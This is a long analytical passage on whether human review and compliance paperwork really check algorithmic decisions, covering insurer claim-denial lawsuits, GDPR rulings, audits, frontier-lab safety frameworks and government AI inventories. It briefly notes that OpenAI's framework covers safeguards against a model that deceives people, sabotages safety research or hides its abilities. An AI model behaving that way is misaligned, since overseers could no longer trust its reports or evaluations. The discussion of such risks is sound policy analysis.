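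Former Cigna executives said that properly processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures it could deny without opening the patient's file. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save roughly $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. If the executives' figure is right, a real review would have cost more than the denial saved, so the denials saved money only because nobody had to do one.

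Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient goes without care because reviews take place after treatment. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approves.

In its formal answer to a class-action complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the allegation about 300,000 claims and 1.2 seconds.

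The plaintiffs say that their insurance plans reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. Cigna replied that doctors use the system and that this satisfies the plans. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that a plan that gives the decision to a medical director does not allow an algorithm to make it, even if a director "pushes the button".

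This is a ruling on what the plans mean. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. The plaintiffs also lost parts of their case in the same order. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, had never gone through PxDx, and those three had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

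By late August 2026 the two sides had nearly finished exchanging documents, and Cigna had handed over almost 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed giving the plaintiffs until the end of October to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

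### UnitedHealth: a target set by the algorithm

The second case concerns authority. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

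Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, also relays the news site STAT's reporting on naviHealth's internal documents. For 2023 the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could have given one patient an extra week, but only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, she could disagree with the algorithm in a few cases, but she risked discipline if she acted as though its projections were generally wrong.

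The "90% error rate" that many posts and articles attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so 90% is likely too high for all denials, but the complaint's figures are not enough to calculate the true rate.

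The pattern is similar across the whole market. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to American public insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures include denials in which no algorithm played a part.

As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs rely on a promise by the insurer. UnitedHealth's plan materials stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, but the suit alleges that nH Predict made them, as the lawyers Chipman and Graham explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026). Several state-law claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them, but the contract claims went ahead, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

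In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Those records could settle much of the dispute about authority. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). At that point the court had not ruled on whether people or the tool had made the decisions.

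### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the rules on human review are themselves at fault, although one could also blame both cases on insurers who cut corners and call for better enforcement. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision.

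Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Besides experiments like those in the previous section, he cites evidence from American courts, where judges see a score that estimates a defendant's risk. Judges regularly depart from the tool's advice, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. That difference is hard to defend, even if detention is sometimes right and the tool too lenient. Green also reports one contrary result, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

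Green also infers from this that requiring human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and excuse. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the ground that judges keep their discretion. The company behind COMPAS, the tool used in the Wisconsin case, acknowledged that the tool can make mistakes and advised that staff should override it where appropriate. If a wrong score then leads to a longer sentence, the vendor can cite this advice and the court can hold the judge responsible. Green concludes that vendors and agencies shift accountability for the algorithm's faults to the person who used it.

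The second conclusion depends on the first, because the two courts would have been right to rely on judges if they did catch most wrong scores. It also involves a guess, since nobody can observe whether Wisconsin would have given up risk scores if its judges had lacked discretion.

Green, who does not want to hand decisions over to machines, proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human review works. He also proposes that the public should be able to examine and approve the justification. If such a rule had applied to Cigna's process, the company would have had to show that a doctor can judge a claim in 1.2 seconds.

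### Is a weak reviewer better than none?

A natural reply to Green is that even a weak reviewer catches some errors. In the benefits example, the caseworkers stopped about two of the day's eight wrong recommendations, and the households affected would be worse off without that review.

But reviewers also change correct recommendations. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the people. The combination gained when the AI was no better than the people. So a weak reviewer is most useful with a weak system and may do harm with a strong one, at least if the goal is average accuracy. An agency might still want a reviewer to catch a rare disaster that hardly affects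 the average.

Green and his critics also make different assumptions about what the agency would do without a reviewer. The critics assume it would use the model anyway, so the two households a day that she spares from an error are a clear gain. Green has in mind an agency that adopts the model because a human will sign each letter. In that case, having a reviewer led to eight errors, of which she caught two. Which assumption fits a given agency depends on its politics, and experiments on reviewers can't settle it.

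The other part of the reply is that a human reviewer gives the affected person someone to appeal to. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured by Cigna, appealed after it refused to pay for a vitamin D test and he received a bill for $350. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

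Van Terheyden won because he reached someone who had the record and did not work for Cigna. The doctor who signed the first letter contributed nothing to that result, and van Terheyden could have made the same appeal against an unsigned letter. Few people get that far. According to one Cigna document, only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. An independent appeal is worth having, but it is a separate safeguard from a doctor's signature before the decision.

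The formal requirement for a reviewer also gave the patients a legal claim, an effect that Green's argument leaves out. The patients say they got no review, and both lawsuits have survived so far because the insurers had promised that a doctor or clinician would decide. If the plans had openly said that software decides, the patients would have had no broken promise to sue over.

### How the law separates real from nominal review

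This distinction matters in European data protection law because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. A nominal reviewer can therefore deprive the applicant of her right to a real one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point to a similar incentive for nominal review in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

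Regulators have tried to address this problem by considering what the reviewer is able to do. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office says that human input must be "meaningful", and that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubberstamped". The European guidance requires the reviewer to have authority and competence. Green finds that such documents also call for the reviewer to understand how the system reaches its results, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

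These requirements match three of the four conditions fairly well. They again omit time, although nobody can weigh all the relevant information in a second. Green complains that none of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely enough to judge a particular arrangement. The guidance easily rules out the process that Cigna's former doctors described, but it is much less clear about a caseworker who opens one attachment in four.

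The EU's highest court took a different approach in the SCHUFA case, testing whether the lender "draws strongly" on the credit score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline. It treated the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court saw that this would leave the applicant without recourse, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did know, denied making the decision.

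The court's test is how far the result depends on the score, so a court can apply it without knowing what a loan officer was thinking. If nearly every applicant with a poor score is refused, having a person send the letter does not change the legal position much. But a careful loan officer would also agree with a highly accurate score nearly every time, and her review could have no legal effect. An organisation that is unsure whether its reviewers do enough could treat its decisions as automated, provided that one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and spend the reviewers' time on people who ask for a second look.

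### When a real check costs as much as the work

Giving reviewers the time, information or authority they lack is expensive, and Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that for much general-purpose AI it is also self-defeating. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean systems built on large language models, which can attempt any task that someone describes in words.

Relins and Birks write that with a narrow tool, the reviewer and the machine do different jobs. A program reports that two faces match, with a known error rate, and the officer adds information the program lacks, for instance that the suspect was in hospital that day, without having to repeat the program's work. A language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, she must either know already what the right summary would be, in which case she did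 not need the model, or work it out, in which case she has done the job herself. Relins and Birks call human review of such work "incoherent", because forces want to save the analyst's time and keep her judgment too. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these exist, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can show how the models behave in police work.

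The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to produce a summary, two and a half to read the file and half an hour to write. A model writes the summary in a minute. If it leaves out a witness who contradicts the others, the analyst can find out only by reading the file. A full check therefore saves her only half an hour, much less than the force hoped for. If she spends ten minutes checking instead, she can catch invented names and wrong dates, but she won't discover the missing witness.

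The argument is weaker where checking work takes less time than doing it, and "incoherent" is too strong a word for those cases. An officer who attended an incident can correct a draft report in a few minutes, because she knows what happened and doesn't have to type the report herself. A claim that comes with a page number takes seconds to verify. Mathematical proofs are the extreme case, since a proof-checking program can confirm in minutes an argument that took months to find. Software tests are a less reliable check. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

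The benefits model falls somewhere between these. If the screen shows "monthly income, from the bank statement, page 2", the caseworker needs a minute to see that the payment was a one-off, while reviewing the whole application takes fifteen. If the model left out a disability allowance, she needs most of the fifteen minutes to find the mistake.

A narrow tool does not guarantee a workable review either. PxDx is very narrow software, a list of permitted pairs. A doctor with the patient's file could have checked a denial without repeating the software's work, but according to the former employees, Cigna did not give its doctors the file.

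Who checks the output matters as much as the type of system. The officer who was at the scene can vouch for the model's draft. A supervisor may have to use the same text a week later to decide whether a child is at risk, and can't tell what it leaves out without calling the officer.

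## Documents that take the place of checks

People who read an impact assessment, an audit certificate or a developer's safety report rely on work that they did not see and usually can't repeat. The document may look the same even if nobody did that work.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the welfare agency wrote its first impact assessment years ago, for a scanner that reads application forms. The agency's lawyer spent three weeks on it, asked the supplier for error rates, and discovered that the scanner misread handwriting. Because her text was thorough, the agency saved it as a template. For the next product, a colleague changes the name at the top and keeps the sentence about staff having tested the system on difficult forms. That sentence was true of the scanner, but nobody has tested the new product. Its assessment still looks better than one a beginner would have written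 honestly from scratch.

An assessment can also come too late to change anything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the GDPR requires an impact assessment before high-risk data processing starts. Canadian federal institutions must answer 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. An agency can meet either deadline and still write the assessment after it has signed the contract, trained its staff and announced the launch. By then, the person completing it knows that managers need a favourable answer.

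The questions reviewers ask can make it easier for a document to take the place of a check. A reviewer can settle "Do you have a documented process for testing the data for bias?" in a minute by asking for the file, but finding out whether the process detects any bias might take her weeks. If she has forty assessments to review, she will prefer the first question, and so will the organisation that has to answer it.

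In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through public life from the 1980s. Auditors could rarely judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examined each organisation's own system for controlling quality. Organisations made themselves auditable by producing procedures and records that an auditor could check. Power feared that audits would become rituals that reassured outsiders without examining the work, or that staff would reshape the work around whatever they could record. He also described a "regress of mistrust", in which outsiders who can't see how well an auditor worked have to trust the auditor instead of the organisation, and somebody then has to audit the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) identifies this regress as a danger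 in AI auditing.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it fairly unclear what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman called these symbolic structures because they signal respect for the law whether or not they change how anyone is treated. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to define what obeying the law meant. The same could happen with the AI Act, since nobody has yet settled what "effective" human oversight is, and providers and their consultants are likely to write the first detailed descriptions of it.

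### One question, two answers

An impact assessment for the benefits model might include the question "How has the agency made sure that the model does not recommend refusing people who qualify?" A formal answer could read:

> The provider has validated the model to a high standard. Trained caseworkers review all recommendations, and the agency monitors accuracy regularly in line with its AI policy.

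All of this may be true, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove it false. If the model recommended refusing one eligible applicant in five, the provider would still have validated it and the caseworkers would still have had their training. The second answer is different:

> On 4 March the agency ran the model on 300 past applications from this region. Two senior caseworkers had separately found every applicant eligible. The model recommended refusing 14 of them, more than the limit of 8 the agency had set in February. The agency has switched off refusal recommendations until a new version passes the same test on new applications.

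An inspector can rerun this test and find out whether the agency lied. Because the agency set the limit in February, it can't look at the 14 errors in March and decide that 14 is acceptable. The answer also reports a result, not just a plan to test later, and the inspector can check whether refusal recommendations are really turned off. If an answer lacks a named test, a threshold, a result or a consequence, the agency has a way to carry on as before.

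The limit of 8 comes from treating the audit as a hypothesis test, as Cen and Alur propose. The auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the agency has decided that the model may wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of eligible people. A model exactly at that limit would make 15 errors in 300 cases on average, but with luck it could make fewer. If the agency has to prove that the model is good enough, the presumption is that the error rate is 5% or more, and the agency needs a result that such a model would reach less than one time in twenty. For a model exactly at the limit,

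P(8 or fewer errors) = 3.4%

P(9 or fewer errors) = 6.5%

so 8 is the most the agency can allow. The 14 errors amount to only 4.7% of the sample, but a model that breaks the 5% limit could easily do that well by chance.

If the presumption is reversed, the model counts as good enough until somebody proves otherwise. A critic would then need at least 22 errors, because a model at the limit would make 21 or more nearly 8% of the time.

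| Wrong refusals among 300 eligible applicants | If the agency must prove the model is good enough | If a critic must prove it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | Passes | Passes |
| 9 to 21 | Fails | Passes |
| 22 or more | Fails | Fails |

Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law. An agency that writes "we have found no evidence of wrongful refusals" has put that burden on the critic, perhaps without anyone noticing. The strict version also has drawbacks. A good model that wrongly refuses only 2% of eligible people would still fail the test about 15% of the time. If two senior caseworkers each spend fifteen minutes on each of the 300 applications, the test takes 150 hours, about a month's work for one person.

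### Auditors and the clients who pay them

An outside auditor could run the same test. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit their own cases to a system and see the outputs, but not how it works inside. That would be enough for the 300 applications, but they acknowledge that it would not show whether the developer had followed good practice.

Lam and colleagues, who all list the audit firm BABL AI as an affiliation, propose a procedure based on documents, in which the client tests its system and the auditor judges the evidence. They concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping, but argue that auditors who run the tests lack the distance to judge them impartially, and that checking a client's evidence is more efficient in large audits. The first argument is partly convincing when one firm designs, runs and grades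 a test. But it is not a reason against rerunning a sample of the client's tests, which would also catch a client that had made up its results.

The audited company often pays for the audit. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if it does not. An external auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose next year's fee. Lam and colleagues accept such fees, which are normal in financial auditing, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The options they mention include banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government choose the auditor. They also want auditors to publish at least part of their results. Most audits of algorithms are currently unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements, so it is hard for outsiders to tell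 a strict auditor from a lenient one.

In 2026 an anonymous critic, DeepDelver, accused the start-up Delve of fabricating compliance evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security credentials such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Neither certifies an AI model, but businesses use them to decide which software suppliers to trust. DeepDelver's *Delve* also alleges that the start-up hosts public "trust pages" listing security measures that its customers never put in place.

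According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked compliance reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Delve had promised compliance in days, though it normally takes six to twelve months. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with the company, and a class action followed.

According to AIChief, Delve replied that it offers templates to help teams document their processes, as other compliance platforms do, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". It added that customers can choose their own auditor or use one from a network of independent, accredited firms that also work with other platforms.

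The matching reports fit both accounts. A shared typing error is good evidence of a shared template, but Delve admits to using templates, and honest security reports also contain a lot of standard wording. To settle the dispute, investigators would have to establish from the auditors' working papers and the companies' own records whether the auditors examined each company's systems before they signed. IANS warns that if the certificates are flawed, the customers that relied on them may be liable.

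### What a reader can verify about a frontier model

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the test results and the safeguards in place.

California's SB 53 made the framework, previously voluntary, a legal requirement. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies mitigations. The developer chooses the thresholds. According to a summary on LexBlog, it must also update the framework every year, publish changes within 30 days, and release a transparency report with each new model. A system card can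 serve as that report. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full versions for at least five years.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

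Readers of these documents can compare a system card with the framework and check the arithmetic, but they can verify much less about the tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company's coding model passed 80% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The card lists 12 passes in 15 scenarios, which matches the percentage, and states that one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. But OpenAI developed the scenarios internally, so outsiders cannot check how hard they are. Outsiders can check more about CVE-Bench, a public benchmark on which the model scored 90%, although OpenAI ran only 34 of its 40 challenges because of technical problems.

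Readers see even less of the case for the safeguards, because OpenAI published only a summary of an internal report and withheld details that might help attackers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group used the full report to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has a good reason for withholding the details, but the public is left with only part of the evidence for the group's conclusion.

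Within days of the model's release in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating triggered a second set of safeguards, against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

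OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which its tests had not shown. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

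The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which supports the critics. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also says that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Even on OpenAI's reading, the framework makes extra safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can yet measure reliably. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

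The dispute also reveals a weakness in the law. A developer can be caught breaking a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific test score, but it can defend itself more easily if the promise is vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the legal floor low because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed.

### METR's list of missing evidence

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the company's models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. However, it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and Anthropic had counted one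 missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to non-public material for the review: an internal Anthropic review, some monitoring results and five passages missing from the public version of the report.

The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but gave readers little idea of how close to two that estimate was.

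METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold in its policy for "dramatic acceleration". These disagreements about whether a threshold had been reached do not establish that Anthropic omitted a safeguard it had promised.

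METR's own main report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), deals with missing evidence differently. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material.

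METR used that right at the start of its report, writing that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table then shows what METR saw but could not describe in public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main entries as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers still can't verify the central estimate, but they know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

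Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a guide to faster AI research could add to the risks METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

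METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. It therefore doesn't depend on its client's fees, as auditors ordinarily do, but it does need Anthropic's permission to come back, and it noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without the company's consent.

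### The case for paperwork

Even a document that fails as a check can later help outsiders hold a company to its promises. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on written promises that a doctor or clinician would decide. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment, rather than just call the release unwise, only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card. SB 53 now penalizes developers for any departure from their own frameworks.

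Documents also preserve evidence that people would otherwise lose or revise. METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public one because Anthropic had written both down. The duty to keep unredacted versions for five years could let California's Attorney General make a similar comparison.

Filling in a document can also lead people to ask questions they otherwise wouldn't. A lawyer who has to state how the benefits model performed on local applications must phone someone to find out, and may learn that nobody ran the test. Edelman's research supports a broader version of this point. She argued that even equal-opportunity offices created mainly for show could bring in staff who took the job seriously and pressed for real changes.

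These benefits depend on what the form requires. Liability can make documents worse, because a cautious lawyer will choose the formal answer about trained caseworkers and regular monitoring over the one that reports 14 errors. The formal answer protects her employer, and it complies with the law if the rule requires only a description of safeguards. A regulator could change her advice by rejecting any answer that lacks a dated test and its result, and by treating a reported failure more leniently than a missing test.

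## Dashboards and inventories that misreport

Ministers and chief executives seldom read impact assessments. They see a figure on a dashboard or in an annual report, such as "95% of our AI systems are compliant", compiled from dozens of assessments.

Suppose the regional government that oversees the invented welfare agency keeps a register of the AI systems in its offices. In each office, a coordinator fills in a form for every system she knows about and marks it "compliant" if she can find a signed impact assessment. Once a quarter, the central digital office divides the number of forms marked compliant by the total number of forms. The minister sees the result as a percentage on a green background.

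Nobody in this reporting chain has to look at an AI system. The minister can't tell from the percentage what the coordinator meant by "compliant", or whether there are systems the coordinator didn't know about.

### How 95% becomes 47.5%

The register lists 100 systems, and the coordinators have marked 95 of them compliant, so the dashboard shows 95%. Auditors then discover that the offices also use 60 unregistered systems. They check a sample of the compliance marks and can confirm only 80% of them. If that rate holds for all 95, the auditors could confirm compliance for 76 of the 160 systems in use, or 47.5%.

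In general,

confirmed coverage = (registered ÷ all systems in use) × (marked compliant ÷ registered) × (share of marks that an independent check confirms)

which here gives 0.625 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.475. The dashboard shows only the middle factor. Neither of the others can exceed 1, so leaving them out can make the figure too high but never too low.

The 47.5% is the share of systems for which somebody has good grounds to claim compliance. The share that would pass a check may be higher, since some of the 60 unregistered systems are probably harmless. But even if all 60 passed, the total would be 136 of 160, or 85%.

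Both missing factors have to be estimated, and the estimates can be rough. If the auditors checked 20 of the 95 marks at random and confirmed 16, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which would put confirmed coverage between 35% and 55%.

Unregistered systems are harder to count. One option is the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which compares two separate catches. Finance staff could search the region's invoices for AI products without looking at the register. If they found 40 systems, 25 of them registered, and those 40 were typical, the register would hold 25/40 or 62.5% of all systems. Since it lists 100, the total would be 100/0.625 = 160. This estimate is too low if the same systems are missing from both lists, as happens when a caseworker opens a free chatbot in her browser, with no invoice or registration form.

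### Systems that never reach the register

New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. In 2026 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, followed up a 2023 audit and found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. Risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the same audit, published on 27 August, agencies were not clearly reporting their AI use to the city's technology office or the public, and people still disagreed about what counts as AI. Without a shared definition, two offices that use the same scheduling program can answer honestly and still differ on whether to list it.

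The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean better reporting, more tools, or both. A register's coverage can fall even as its count reaches a record. If it grows from 100 entries to 130 while the number of systems in use grows from 160 to 220, coverage drops from 62.5% to 59%. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to analyse the agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. It was due by June, but shortly before the school year began in September, City & State could report little about it beyond six budgeted positions.

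DiNapoli's 2025 audit of New York state agencies found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined otherwise. The office said its newly appointed chief AI officer was already building a stronger framework.

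US federal agencies must by law keep inventories of their AI uses and, where practicable, publish them. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the department initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). All 66 were on the department's internal list, and it had excluded them from the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). A more thorough search for systems would not have prevented the omission, because the department already knew about these uses.

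The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not explain why the agency had not published one earlier, because they lacked records and the responsible staff had changed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of small business programmes.

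Federal AI inventories leave out some systems because the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement, as GAO noted in its work on generative AI. Defense officials counted 378 AI uses in the department as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report on the military. A federal total based on the required inventories will omit these uses, even if every civilian agency reports perfectly.

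### Marks that nobody checked

Inventories can overstate AI use as well as leave out information. GAO's first review of federal inventories, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that only five of 20 agencies had provided complete information. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Of the roughly 1,200 current and planned uses the agencies reported, only about 200 were in operation.

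DHS also listed a cybersecurity use that wasn't AI in its AI inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the department did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly. The department's technology directorate had reviewed all 21 entries when the inventory launched, but had not checked whether each one was AI, according to FedScoop's *DHS's initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn't AI*. Officials said they relied on the department's component agencies for accuracy. Entries that aren't AI can raise a compliance figure. If the invented region added 100 spreadsheets to its register and marked them all compliant, the compliance rate on its dashboard would rise from 95% to 97.5%.

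The best measurement of how far self-reported ratings can differ from independent ones comes from outside AI. Federal agencies' chief information officers rate the risk of their own technology investments on a public website, the IT Dashboard. For GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, auditors rated 53 of these investments themselves, using documents on each investment's risks. They agreed with the agency on 27, found more risk in 24 and found less risk in two.

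If agency officials had been careless but unbiased, they would have overstated risk about as often as they understated it, and GAO would have found more risk in at least 24 of the 26 disagreements only about once in 190,000 tries. The difference between the two sets of ratings is therefore systematic. The agencies may have been optimistic, or GAO's auditors may have been stricter. Some of the gap also comes from outdated ratings, because agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 as promptly as their own procedures required.

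### Protocols without results, and entries out of date

Even a correct inventory entry can show that an agency has set up a safeguard but not whether it works. ICE uses an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by another agency. According to ICE's entry in the DHS inventory, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the underlying models. The entry's response to a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes reports that the entry gives no results or performance rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often the app matches the wrong person.

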